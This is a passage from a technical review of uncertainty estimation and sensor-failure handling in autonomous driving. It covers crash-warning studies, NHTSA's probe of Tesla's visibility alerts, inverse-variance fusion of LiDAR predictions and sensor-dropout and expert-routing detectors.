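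*Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion* (Xue, Kam and colleagues, 2026) also treats the spread around a diffusion model's trajectory as aleatoric. Its method for robots measures how quickly the learned probability falls off around a trajectory, rather than drawing many samples. The faster the fall, the narrower the band of likely positions. The method then rescales the bands to make the observed paths in separate data as probable as possible. This rescaling improved the fit in all four settings of a pedestrian-forecasting test.

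### Calibration and broken sensors

None of the papers on the five driving planners reports a similar check on uncertainty. Gao and colleagues call UniUncer's widths "well-calibrated" but support this with example pictures. Ryu and colleagues cite poor calibration in existing planners as a reason for building SUPER-AD, but they judge their own method by its driving scores. Poor calibration is a bigger problem for a fixed threshold such as EnDfuser's than for ranking paths, because the same variance may mean something different in another town or after retraining.

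The published tests of these planners also don't include deliberately broken sensors. Some scenes contain rain or darkness, but Cao and colleagues removed recordings with water droplets or strong lens flare before building navhard's rendered scenes. Mimir drives without LiDAR on navhard, whose rendered scenes have no LiDAR data, but its designers replaced the LiDAR input with a learned substitute in advance. The test therefore doesn't show what happens if the sensor fails during a drive.

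*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) added severe random noise to the camera images of several NAVSIM planners. DiffusionDrive, which UniUncer, SUPER-AD and Mimir build on, scored 78.9 on the version 1 measure even after adapting to the noisy input. Xing and colleagues list its score on clean images as 88.1. The test didn't include any of the three uncertainty-aware versions, so it is unknown whether their uncertainty estimates would have reduced the drop in score.

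## Does rising uncertainty warn of a crash in time?

An uncertainty estimate can warn of a crash only if it rises early enough for the car or driver to act and stays low the rest of the time. A group at Oxford University measured both in simulators in 2018 and 2019. On public roads, the nearest equivalent is a US investigation of the software that is meant to warn Tesla drivers when the cameras can't see well.

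### What the car can do with a warning

Slowing down helps even when the warning comes late. A car travelling at 65 mph (29 m/s) that brakes gently at 2 m/s² for three seconds slows to 23 m/s and loses 37% of its kinetic energy. A needless slowdown does little harm on an empty road, but it is unpleasant and sometimes risky in traffic. The Brake Report's *NHTSA closes Tesla phantom braking probe* (2026) describes Teslas that typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed. NHTSA had 314 complaints when it opened an investigation in February 2022. It closed the case in 2026, after complaints had fallen sharply.

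Stopping takes longer than slowing down. Braking hard at 7 m/s², a car needs about four seconds and 60 m to stop from 65 mph, but only about one second and 3 m from 15 mph. A false alarm that leaves a car stationary in a motorway lane creates a new danger, so stopping needs a much lower false-alarm rate than slowing down.

Handing over to the driver needs the most time, because the driver has to react before anything else happens. If a driver needs four seconds to look up, work out what is wrong and take control, a car at 65 mph travels 116 m before the driver can brake. Frequent false alarms could also teach drivers to ignore takeover requests. A system that almost never requests a takeover can lead to automation complacency, which Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) describes as the tendency of people to become less vigilant when a car handles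 routine driving smoothly.

The car could switch to a fallback, such as a second planner that uses other sensors, within a frame or two. The switch needs little warning if the fallback can drive out of the situation, and a false alarm does little harm if the fallback drives nearly as well as the main system. But the fallback must not share the fault, as PMP-net's fallback would if a camera failed.

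### Wrong steering angles

In a 2018 study, Michelmore and colleagues trained two modified PilotNets on images from Udacity's driving simulator. One network output a steering angle, and the researchers measured its uncertainty as the variance across 128 dropout passes per frame. The other classified the angle into one of 200 bins, each a quarter of a degree wide. For that network, they could also calculate mutual information, which measures how much the passes disagree.

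To find out whether uncertainty was higher when the steering was wrong, the researchers took 200 random test images and drew the predicted direction on each as a straight line covering about three seconds of driving. They labelled an image safe if the line stayed on the road and unsafe otherwise. This test is crude because a real car keeps adjusting its steering. On a bend, the line may leave the road even if the network's next command is sensible, so some images may have been labelled unsafe because of the road's shape.

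The researchers scored each measure by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random unsafe image has higher uncertainty than a random safe one. The first network's variance scored 0.64, only slightly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing, and the second network's mutual information scored 0.77. With a threshold of 0.612, mutual information flagged 81% of the unsafe images and 28% of the safe ones.

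These scores come from two different networks, so they don't show that mutual information is the better measure in general. The network with bins also drove better, crashing at most about once per lap on average, compared with twice for the other.

### The seconds before a crash

The researchers then let the networks drive until they crashed, and compared the uncertainty a few seconds before each crash with the uncertainty before normal driving. Mutual information was again the best indicator and was most informative three seconds ahead. At that point, a threshold of 0.501 caught 73% of crashes and gave false alarms in 28% of normal cases.

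The simulated car travelled at about 15 mph (6.7 m/s), so it covered 20 m in three seconds, which is plenty of room to stop. At 65 mph, a car covers 87 m in three seconds. Hard braking takes 60 m of that, so it must begin within a second, which is too soon to hand over to a driver who needs four seconds to take control.

The lead time might also shrink at higher speeds. If uncertainty rises because a difficult bend has come into view 20 m ahead, a car at 65 mph reaches the bend in 0.7 seconds. Michelmore and colleagues left tests at other speeds to future work.

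They published timings for five crashes:

| Crash | Uncertainty first crossed the threshold | Clearest peak in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 s before | 3.0 s before |
| 2 | 7.5 s before | 5.2 s before |
| 3 | 7.0 s before | 2.7 s before |
| 4 | 6.5 s before | 1.2 s before |
| 5 | 6.7 s before | 4.5 s before |

The early crossings are weak evidence that rising uncertainty warns of a crash. If 28% of normal moments exceed the threshold, the chance of at least one crossing in seven seconds of safe driving is 1 − 0.72⁷, or 90%, even with only one independent check per second.

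The peaks are harder to explain by chance, but a controller can't recognise a peak until the uncertainty has started to fall again. In the fourth crash, that would have left the controller about a second to react.

Five crashes are too few to establish a typical warning time. The researchers also chose the threshold using the same data that produced the 73% and 28% figures, so both would probably be somewhat worse on new drives.

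### Most alarms would be false

How often an alarm is right depends on how rare crashes are. Suppose one moment in 1,000 comes three seconds before a crash. Out of 100,000 moments, 100 precede a crash, and the detector flags 73 of them. It also flags 28% of the other 99,900, which is 27,972 false alarms. The share of correct alarms is

73 / (73 + 27,972) = 0.0026

or about one in 384. The car would spend nearly 17 minutes of every hour in a state of alarm.

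For half of the alarms to be correct at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 28% to 0.07%. Requiring several high readings in a row might help, but neighbouring frames look alike, so a false alarm in one is likely to persist in the next. A one-second check would also use up a third of the three-second lead time.

The assumed rate of one moment in 1,000 is high for road driving. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) gives Tesla's figure of 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between crashes that set off an airbag while its driver-assistance system was engaged. At an average of 30 mph, 5.1 million miles takes about 610 million seconds. If each second counts as a moment, about one alarm in 235 million would come before such a crash.

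That calculation is too harsh, because attentive drivers prevent many crashes, and a good system should warn of those near misses too. Some of the simulator's "false" alarms may have been near misses, since the study counted any moment that didn't end in a crash as normal.

Even so, the signal carries some information. From the base rate of one in 1,000, an alarm raises the risk of a crash to one in 384, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to about one in 2,700. A controller could reduce speed a little when uncertainty is high, but the added risk is far too small to justify asking the driver to take over at every alarm.

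### What a statistical guarantee covers

The follow-up, by Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, moved to CARLA and compared three ways of approximating a Bayesian network. All three produce a collection of plausible networks, whose answers can then be compared:

- Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units.
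- Variational inference fits a bell curve to each uncertain weight and draws random weights from it.
- Hamiltonian Monte Carlo moves through the possible weight settings in steps and keeps a sample of them. With unlimited computing time, the sample would match the true distribution.

The sampled networks differed only in their last few layers and shared the same fixed weights in the earlier layers, which process the image. Feature collapse in those earlier layers could therefore lead all the networks to agree on a wrong answer.

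The study's main safety measure is the probability that the car stays within a safe area for the whole of a fixed period. The researchers estimate it by simulating many drives and counting the successes. A standard result, the Chernoff bound, gives the number of drives n that they need:

n > ln(2/γ) / (2θ²)

Here θ is the largest acceptable error in the estimate and γ is the chance of exceeding it. For 95% confidence, n must be at least 738 drives to keep the error within 0.05, and at least 18,445 to keep it within 0.01.

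The guarantee covers only the error from simulating a limited number of drives. An estimate of 0.91 ± 0.05 means the car would succeed in roughly 86% to 96% of drives in the same simulator with the same mix of conditions. It doesn't mean the car is safe or that the simulator resembles a real road.

In the roundabout test, the results depended heavily on the mix of conditions. The car started about 10 m from the entrance and had to take the first exit. The researchers trained the networks only in clear weather at noon but also tested them in other weather. Variational inference stayed safe with an estimated probability of 0.91, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with 0.77. Dropout had a perfect score in the training conditions and scored 0.87 across all conditions except rain, but including rain lowered its score to 0.58.

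The drop from 0.87 to 0.58 is one-third, which would fit a test that weighted three types of weather equally and in which every drive in the rain failed. If so, the same network would score 0.78 in a city where it rains on one drive in ten. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, in theory the most accurate method, also drove worse than variational inference here, because its outputs varied widely and took the car outside the boundary more often.

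### Braking for an obstacle

The follow-up also tested whether uncertainty could prevent a collision. The car started 40 m from a stationary vehicle, and at every frame the software calculated a "decision confidence", the share of sampled networks whose steering lies within a chosen distance of the command the car is about to follow. If 65 of 100 sampled networks steer within that distance, the confidence is 0.65.

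| Reading | Response |
|---|---|
| Confidence at least 0.7, but mutual information above 0.45 | Slow down |
| Confidence from 0.6 up to 0.7 | Slow down and alert the operator |
| Confidence below 0.6 | Brake and tell the operator to take over |

The Chernoff bound applies to this confidence too, with sampled networks in place of simulated drives. Estimating it to within 0.05 with 95% probability would take 738 passes per frame. The 128 passes used in the 2018 study guarantee an estimate only to within 0.12, which is more than the 0.1 gap between the thresholds of 0.6 and 0.7.

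Michelmore and colleagues estimated the safety of the network with variational inference. In unfamiliar conditions, it was 0.00 without the warning system and 0.90 with it, each with a margin of 0.05. In the conditions the network had trained on, safety was 1.00 and the car never stopped to request help.

This result is much better than the 2018 crash predictions, but the task was easier. The researchers set the thresholds after watching how uncertainty changed on earlier runs towards the obstacle. Every crash also had the same cause, so the system needed to recognise only one pattern.

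The comparison also doesn't include a drive in unfamiliar conditions with no obstacle. A system that brakes whenever the scene looks unfamiliar would pass both published tests, because it would avoid the obstacle in strange weather and drive normally in the training conditions. But it would also stop on an empty road in the rain. The study doesn't report any human takeovers, so the 0.90 is evidence for automatic braking, not for handing control to a human driver.

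### Tesla's visibility warnings

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) requires a human driver to supervise it at all times. Tesla introduced its visibility detector when it began to drop radar in mid-2021. NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation of FSD in poor visibility in October 2024, after four crashes. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles.

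The upgrade document lists the nine crashes in which the detector allegedly missed conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or warned the driver too late. Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed other crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA also planned to examine six more recent incidents. The agency believes that crashes may have gone unreported, because Tesla described gaps in its data that kept it from identifying them consistently.

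Tesla started work on an improved detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal November 2023 crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes. In April 2025, Tesla also announced "direct photon-counting", a way of processing raw camera data that it said eliminates the effect of glare. When NHTSA upgraded the investigation, it still didn't know when the improved detector had reached customers or which cars had it.

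Nine crashes can't show how well the detector works, because they are all cases in which the warning may have failed, and the number of timely warnings and false alarms is unknown. In a July 2026 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for those counts, the detector's thresholds, and any research on how quickly drivers react. It also asked how Tesla had reduced needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes had made the detector miss more real cases.

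In the letter, NHTSA also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A silent yellow message is less annoying when it is a false alarm, but a driver looking away from the screen may not notice it. NHTSA wrote that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded the system's abilities, or that they needed to intervene. It asked Tesla to explain public statements such as "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions", which might make drivers less likely to expect a handover.

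Tesla had until 12 August to reply. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those about alert thresholds and needless braking.

Much of the reply may never become public. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) for an earlier set of answers, Tesla argued that competitors could use the details to improve their own technology. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records another reply with no public version. The July letter mentions a "confidence value" that triggers alerts, but the public documents don't explain how Tesla calculates it. The crashes are therefore not a test of dropout, variational inference or any other published uncertainty method.

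By early December 2026, there were no reports that NHTSA had closed the investigation or that Tesla had issued a recall over it. If the agency finds a safety defect and Tesla doesn't recall the cars, a panel would consider whether to force a recall, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode*.

An alert about poor visibility helps little if the driver who should take over is asleep. In October, a Tesla drove into a closed section of a California freeway and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. Digital Trends reported that the driver told investigators he had been asleep with FSD engaged, though investigators had not confirmed that the system was active.

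Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD to a group of early users in November. In the release notes, included in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), Tesla promises better speed handling in bad weather, which could reduce the need for a late warning. It also lists driver monitoring that works better with hats and sunglasses but is less strict in the faster driving modes, where a distracted driver has the least time to take over.

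## What happens when a sensor fails for a moment?

A fault that lasts half a second ends before a driver could take the wheel, so the car has to handle it without help. MIT CSAIL's *More efficient lidar sensing for self-driving cars* gives the example of glare at the end of a tunnel, which can briefly blind a car's cameras. The car can steer by the last good frames for a short distance if its software can detect that the current frame is bad.

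*Efficient and Robust LiDAR-Based End-to-End Navigation* (Liu, Amini and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to a full-size car with a LiDAR. Its network predicts the curvature of the path at the car's current position and at points further ahead, and estimates the epistemic uncertainty of each prediction.

### Steering from raw LiDAR

A LiDAR like the one on the test car produces more than two million points per second. Many earlier networks flattened the points into a 2D image to save computation, which lost part of the geometry. The MIT network, Fast-LiDARNet, keeps all three dimensions. The software divides the space around the car into cubes 20 cm wide, which reduces each sweep to about 40,000 points. Most of the cubes are empty, so the network uses sparse convolutions, which compute only at the occupied ones.

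Sparse convolutions need little arithmetic, but they spend much of their time fetching data from scattered places in memory. Halving the channels in an existing 3D network should cut the arithmetic to a quarter, but it made the network only 1.1 times faster. Liu and colleagues therefore reorganised the memory access and used a coarser grid, fewer layers and fewer channels. Together, these changes made the processing about nine times faster.

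Fast-LiDARNet processes 11 sweeps per second on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Xavier, a compact computer for robots, and the LiDAR produces 10. That leaves no time for the repeated passes that dropout requires, so the researchers used evidential regression.

The full network also receives a street map with the route in red, as the 2018 curvature network does. One of the full network's two output branches returns the curvatures, and the other returns the four evidential numbers that give each prediction's variance. The car steers by the curvatures and uses the variance only to decide how much weight to give each prediction. The variance describes the second branch's own steering estimate, so the method assumes that the two branches tend to be wrong at the same time.

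Training used 29 km of suburban driving. The researchers also rotated the point clouds by up to 10 degrees and adjusted the target curvatures so that the car would return to the centre line within 20 m. A version trained without these rotated examples often crashed.

### Storing predictions for the road ahead

When the car has travelled a distance d, the network predicts the curvature at d, d + 1 m, d + 2 m and so on, and the software stores these predictions. By the time the car reaches a given spot, the software has several predictions for it, including one from the current sweep, one made a metre back and one made two metres back.

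The software matches each prediction to a place by distance travelled, so the predictions stay aligned if the car speeds up or slows down. It estimates this distance from the car's motion sensors. Small errors don't build up enough to matter, because the estimate only has to be accurate over the few metres that the predictions cover.

The simplest way to combine the predictions is a plain average. Hybrid Evidential Fusion, the researchers' method, weights each prediction xᵢ by the inverse of its variance Vᵢ:

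curvature = Σ(xᵢ/Vᵢ) / Σ(1/Vᵢ)

If the errors are independent and centred on zero, this formula gives the weighted average with the smallest variance. Predictions from neighbouring sweeps are not really independent, since they come from the same network and nearly the same view, but the formula still gives very little weight to a prediction with a large variance.

Suppose the LiDAR fails for one sweep while the car is in a right-hand bend. The store holds three good predictions for the car's current position, but the prediction from the failed sweep is badly wrong.

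| Prediction made | Curvature (per metre) | Variance | 1/variance | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m back | 0.020 | 0.00001 | 100,000 | 33.3% |
| 2 m back | 0.022 | 0.00001 | 100,000 | 33.3% |
| 1 m back | 0.021 | 0.00001 | 100,000 | 33.3% |
| Now, during the fault | −0.10 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.03% |

The plain average is (0.020 + 0.022 + 0.021 − 0.10)/4 = −0.009, which steers the car left in a right-hand bend. The weighted average is 0.021, a right turn with a radius of about 48 m, almost the same as without the fault.

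The algorithm as printed scales the weights so that they add up to 1, then unnecessarily divides the weighted sum by the number of predictions. Taken literally, this would turn 0.021 into 0.005 and send the car wide in every bend. The extra division is probably an error in the paper, since the car could hardly have driven that way.

The weights depend only on the ratios between the variances, so they would be the same if every variance were ten times as large. This removes one objection to evidential regression, that the overall size of its epistemic estimate depends on a setting the designers choose. But the method still needs the variance to be higher on bad sweeps than on good ones.

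### Failures every 50 metres

The researchers tested the method on a Toyota Prius that had to stay in its lane on a test track, and triggered a LiDAR failure every 50 m. For this test they used versions of the network without the map. They compared four variants, each with and without the failures:

- a network that outputs only curvature, with the car following the current prediction
- the two-branch network, with the car again following the current prediction
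- the two-branch network with a plain average of current and stored predictions
- the two-branch network with inverse-variance weights

The first two variants drove about equally well, so adding the evidential branch made little difference by itself. Plain averaging improved on both when no sensor failed, because small errors in single sweeps partly cancel out. When a sensor did fail, averaging spread the bad predictions over a longer stretch of road.

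In the example above, the failed sweep also produced predictions for the next three metres. If those are also −0.10, the plain average stays at −0.009 for four metres. A car that follows only the current prediction would steer at −0.10 for one metre and then recover. The total heading error is about 7 degrees either way, so averaging makes the error smaller at each moment but longer-lasting. Liu and colleagues, however, report that averaging amplified the error. One possible reason is that a steering system can't fully carry out a sharp command that lasts a tenth of a second, but can carry out a milder one that lasts longer.

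The inverse-variance version drove best in both conditions, and MIT CSAIL reports that the system reduced the number of times a human had to take over. The size of the improvement is unknown because the researchers marked the takeovers on maps of the track but gave no counts, and they drove each variant only twice per condition, at fixed speeds.

They also don't give the length of the track, how long each sensor failure lasted or what the failed data looked like. If the course was about as long as the 1 km that the group drove in its 2018 navigation test, two runs would include roughly 40 sensor failures. Even if the car handled all 40 correctly, that result would be compatible with a true rate of mishandling them of up to 7%.

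In a separate test, the car started at an angle to the road and had 10 seconds to return to a stable position. The success rate was 0.89 with either kind of averaging, and 0.86 and 0.85 for the two variants without it. The margins of error were 0.07 to 0.08, so the benefit of averaging is uncertain. Weighting the average by uncertainty did not raise the success rate, which is unsurprising because the LiDAR worked throughout and there was no failed sweep to discount.

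### Faults the method can't bridge

The good predictions made before the failure run out. In the example, three metres after the LiDAR fails, all four predictions for the car's current position come from failed sweeps. Each has a high variance, but the weights must add up to 1, so each gets 25% and the car steers at −0.10. Predicting further ahead would help, though distant predictions are usually less accurate. Predictions that reach 20 m ahead also run out sooner at higher speeds, lasting two seconds at 10 m/s and 0.7 seconds at motorway speed.

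The variances could still provide a warning. If the errors are independent, the variance of the weighted average is 1/Σ(1/Vᵢ). The standard deviation of that average is 0.0018 when one sweep in four has failed and 0.05, nearly 30 times as large, when all four have. A controller could brake when the standard deviation rises that much, but the published algorithm returns only a steering value.

A sudden obstacle causes the opposite problem, because the car should then follow the newest prediction. Suppose three stored predictions are to drive straight on, with a variance of 0.00001 each. A fallen branch then appears, and the current prediction is a swerve with a curvature of 0.05. This prediction has a higher variance, 0.0001, because the scene is unusual. A car that followed only the current sweep would make the full swerve, and a plain average would give a curvature of 0.0125. The weighted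 average, which handles a broken sensor best, does worst here because its curvature is only 0.0016, which is almost straight on.

Liu and colleagues recognise that an unexpected event can make the current prediction either extremely important or completely wrong. A high variance doesn't show which has happened. Their experiments don't include sudden obstacles, and MIT CSAIL lists bad weather and interaction with other vehicles as next steps.

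The last weak point is that the network can be confident in a prediction made from faulty data. If the failed sweep in the table had the same variance as the others, the weighted average would equal the plain one, −0.009. If its variance were ten times lower than theirs, the result would be −0.07, which is worse than ignoring uncertainty. This can happen with evidential regression because its training doesn't guarantee a high variance on unfamiliar input. A LiDAR that returns no points is probably easier to handle than one whose data looks like a plausible but different road.

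### Using the median

A median doesn't need an uncertainty estimate. In the example, the median of the four predictions is 0.0205, close to the weighted average. Jiang (2026), in *Median Temporal Ensembling*, studied the use of a median for robot arms, whose control networks also produce overlapping predictions. Jiang points out that one bad prediction can move a mean arbitrarily far. The median stays within the range of the good predictions as long as they are in the majority.

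In a simulation, a robot arm had to move a can into a bin, and most moments had seven or eight predictions of the action to take. The standard method averaged them, with slightly more weight on recent ones. When the camera frames were blank for two of every seven predictions, the success rate fell from 1.00 to 0.51 with averaging, and using the median raised it to 0.69. With three blank frames in seven, the rates were 0.12 with averaging and 0.185 with the median, and with four, both methods failed every time. The median didn't help more because the wrong action predicted from a blank frame was often within the range of the good ones.

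The effect depended heavily on the kind of fault. A camera that froze on an old image for just as long lowered the success rate by at most 0.08. Software that repeats the last good frame may therefore do much less harm than filling the gap with zeros, at least for gaps this short.

Jiang's comparison doesn't include inverse-variance weights, which have different strengths from the median. If three of the four predictions in the driving example were faulty, the median would be −0.10, while inverse-variance weights would still give 0.021. The median would do better if the network were confident in a single faulty prediction. Neither method can correct a fault that shifts every prediction by the same amount.

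### Memory in recent planners

Most planners in recent research store internal features or earlier plans instead of steering values, but the effects of bad frames can spread through this kind of memory too. *ReSMap* (2026) presents a network that draws a live map from cameras and satellite images. On one dataset, adding memory raised its map score from 67.4 to 75.8 with working cameras. With every camera blank, it scored 30.9 with memory and 46.9 without. *ReSMap* traces the difference to blank frames that had accumulated in the memory. This is an extreme case, since the cameras never recovered.

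The planner in *RCT-AD* (Dey, Yin and colleagues, 2026) scores each frame's reliability from 0 to 1 before storing it, using five signals that include image blur, detection confidence and agreement with the previous frame. Frames that score at least 0.85 go into memory. The planner blends a lower-scoring frame with the most reliable stored one, weighting each by its score, after correcting for the car's movement. A frame with a score of 0.4 would still make up 31% of a blend with one at 0.9. If repeated blending doesn't bring the score up to 0.85, the planner uses the stored frame instead.

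The system reached an object-detection score of 55.6 with both memory and the reliability check, 48.1 with memory alone, and 52.0 with the check alone. Dey and colleagues didn't test a version with neither, so we can't tell from these figures whether unchecked memory is worse than no memory. They also used recorded drives without deliberate sensor faults.

Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2026) took another approach in *RESBev*, training a network to predict the current bird's-eye view from the previous one and the car's motion. In a preliminary test with noisy images, they measured how well the detected vehicles overlapped with the real ones. The damaged frame alone scored 15.5, two ways of mixing it with past frames scored 20.2 and 22.3, and a prediction that ignored the damaged frame scored 30.1.

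Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that such a prediction can't include a car that has just driven into view. Their full system therefore uses the prediction to search the damaged frame for usable detail, and a learned gate controls how much of that detail to add. The gate has to distinguish whether a surprising frame shows a fault or a real change, as the variance weights had to with the fallen branch.

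Some planners are designed more to guard against outdated memory. *Not All History Helps* (2026) points out that earlier plans can mislead when a car brakes, stops or restarts, and weights the previous plan according to the situation. *MomADv2* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that reuses an earlier plan only if the route command is the same, and relies on it less the more it differs from the current plan. This makes sense when the cameras work and the situation has changed. During a brief camera fault, however, the current plan is the faulty one, so the rule would reduce the influence of the earlier plans just when the car needs them.

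### One network for each sensor

A car with several sensors can also switch to one that still works. In *Ensemble Bayesian Decision Making with Redundant Deep Perceptual Control Policies*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2018) gave each sensor its own network, which could drive the car alone. One network used GPS data, one used the left camera and one used the right camera. Each network predicted a steering command and its aleatoric variance, and ten dropout passes were used to estimate the epistemic variance. Twenty times per second, the system gave control to the network with the lowest total variance.

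Lee and colleagues considered weighting the three commands by inverse variance but decided against it because of the fork problem, in which two equally confident networks might steer to opposite sides of an obstacle. Averaging over time has the same weakness. When Liu and colleagues gave their network a map without a route, it alternated between left and right as the car entered a junction, then made a wide, unstable turn.

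The test vehicle was one-fifth the size of a real car and drove around an oval track. The networks had learned from 100 laps driven by an automatic controller at a target speed of 5 m/s. The researchers simulated faults by making the GPS position jump off the track and by adding grey bars to the camera images. Without faults, each network could drive until the battery ran out. With faults in its own sensor, each network crashed almost immediately in all ten runs. The combined system drove three runs of 17 laps each without a crash.

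The table gives the share of the time that each network was in control.

| Faulty sensor | GPS network | Left-camera network | Right-camera network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4% | 13.9% | 12.7% |
| GPS | 22.7% | 42.7% | 34.6% |
| Left camera | 72.5% | 10.0% | 17.5% |
| Both cameras | 83.6% | 8.1% | 8.3% |

False GPS positions raised the GPS network's variance by orders of magnitude, while the grey bars only about doubled the left-camera network's variance. A camera network with doubled variance may sometimes still have the lowest variance of the three. The faults came and went during the affected laps, so a network could regain control when its sensor was working.

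The camera faults were a fairly easy test, because the GPS network was in control most of the time anyway. The car also drove on the same track and in the same direction as in training, and the three sensors never all failed at once.

Choosing between separate networks requires their variances to be on the same scale. If the GPS network were overconfident by a factor of ten, it would stay in control in many situations where a camera network would steer better. In Liu and colleagues' method, this error cancels out because all the predictions come from one network. Switching can also make the steering jump, and Lee and colleagues left the stability of the car during a switch to future work. But switching to a working sensor can guide the car for longer than stored predictions, which run out after a few metres.

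## What happens when a sensor stays damaged or only partly works?

Stored predictions can't help a car that has mud on its camera lens or a LiDAR with half its beams missing. The car must stop, keep driving with the damaged data, or work out which data is still good.

### Damaged sensors on a real street

Lambertenghi and colleagues road-tested two systems that process damaged data as if it were normal. The researchers' Passat drove at a constant 20 km/h while software altered its live sensor data. They started each disturbance at its highest severity and lowered it one level after each failure. Sixteen of the 72 disturbances took too long to compute during a drive, leaving 36 for the camera and 20 for LiDAR.

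At the highest severity, 15 of the 36 camera disturbances made the car fail. Simulated snowflakes were among the worst, because at every severity except the lowest, the steering swung so wildly at the start that the researchers couldn't begin the run. False colours led to collisions after 13% to 57% of the route, and simulated sun glare made the car turn too little in a bend about halfway along the route.

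Errors on recordings predicted these results poorly. A filter that keeps mainly the edges in an image caused a mean squared steering error of only 0.10, but at full strength the run ended in a collision. Simulated raindrops caused an error of 0.80, but the car finished the route. None of the five combinations of disturbance and severity with the largest errors on recordings were among the five that failed most on the road.

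The modular LiDAR system grouped laser points into obstacles and planned a path around them. Of the 20 disturbances applied to it, 16 caused a failure at some severity and six did so at all three levels, mostly through collisions. Randomly thinning the points removed about a quarter of the detections on recordings, yet the car finished. The car failed every time under impulse noise, even though 96% of the detections remained. Lambertenghi and colleagues noticed that parked vehicles briefly disappeared from the detections and reappeared during such drives, which may have kept the planner from settling on a path.

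Training on damaged images helped the camera network cope with real disturbances. The researchers added one altered copy of every training image, retrained the network and drove both versions with mud on the windscreen, raindrops, sun glare and a wet road. The original network finished one of 12 runs, and the retrained one finished all 12. However, 12 successes are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 22%, and the training images came from the same street as the test runs.

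The retrained network still outputs a single steering value with no measure of confidence. A fair test of an uncertainty-aware method should therefore compare it with a plain network that has also trained on damaged data. Success with simulated faults may also not carry over to real ones. The original network coped with the heaviest simulated raindrops but failed in all three runs with real ones, although those runs used a longer route.

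### Training with a sensor missing

A network with several sensors can also be trained for the complete loss of one. *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation* (Liu, Siravuru and colleagues, 2017) calls this method Sensor Dropout. Unlike Monte Carlo dropout, it removes entire sensors, and does so only during training.

Their network controlled a simulated racing car using physical measurements such as speed, a laser scanner and a camera. During training, the software picked one of the seven possible combinations of working sensors at random and set the features from the others to zero. It then multiplied the remaining features by

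(number of features from all sensors) / (number of features from the remaining sensors)

so that later layers would receive a similar total signal. Camera images supplied 87.9% of the features. Without them, the software multiplies the rest by 1/0.121, or about 8.3.

Mild sensor noise lowered this network's score by 9.8%, compared with 51.7% for a system with a separate controller for each sensor and a learned switch between them. But the track had no other cars or obstacles, and in the tests with missing sensors, the software already had information on which ones had failed.

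Sensor dropout is now common in networks that detect objects with cameras and LiDAR. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, trained modified versions of existing detectors with both sensors half of the time, only cameras a quarter of the time and only LiDAR the remaining quarter. When the LiDAR data disappeared, the original detectors scored 0.0 out of 100 even though every camera still worked, because they had learned to use camera features only in combination with LiDAR. The modified versions, which also have a camera pathway that works without LiDAR, scored up to 34.7.

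### Specialist modules

*Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents MoME, a detector that divides the work among three specialist modules. One uses only camera features, one only LiDAR features, and one both. MoME starts with a fixed set of candidate objects, each tied to a location. For each candidate, a router compares the camera and LiDAR features in a small window around that location, then assigns the candidate to one specialist.

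With working sensors, the router sent 94% of candidates to the combined specialist. When LiDAR failed, it sent 92% to the camera specialist, and when all cameras failed, it sent every candidate to the LiDAR specialist. The detection score without LiDAR was 42.5, compared with 38.3 for CMT, a detector that trains with sensor dropout but has no specialists. Routing added only 4 ms per frame.

Since the router assigns each candidate separately, it can handle some partial failures. When LiDAR covered only the 120 degrees in front of the car, the router sent 62% of the candidates to the camera specialist, and MoME scored 50.6 to CMT's 43.9. But each specialist either uses a sensor or ignores it, so if mud covers part of an image, the router can't discount only the muddy pixels. With simulated mud on the cameras, MoME scored 65.6, CMT 65.0, and SparseFusion, which has no router of this kind, 67.2.

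Training contributes to the problem, because Park and colleagues removed only complete sensors. *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (Dong, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) later tested MoME on poor images. MoME did worse with bad images than with none, scoring 63.8 with every camera switched off, 50.7 with heavy simulated rain on the lenses and 44.6 in simulated darkness. BEVFusion, a widely used detector without specialists, scored 60.0 in the rain and 58.8 in the dark.

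The likely cause is that the router had learned to recognise missing sensors but not ones producing poor data. The router still sent 99% of the candidates to the combined specialist in Park and colleagues' own tests on real night scenes.

Dong and colleagues add a small module to an existing detector to estimate reliability for each patch of ground. The module is trained to predict the share of LiDAR points that remain after simulated damage, so a patch left with two of its four points has a target of 0.5. When a 90-degree sector of the LiDAR data was missing, the module raised BEVFusion's score from 54.7 to 56.9. It helped more in rain and darkness, but those conditions affect the whole image and are corrected by a different part of the module.

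### A reliability estimate for every cell

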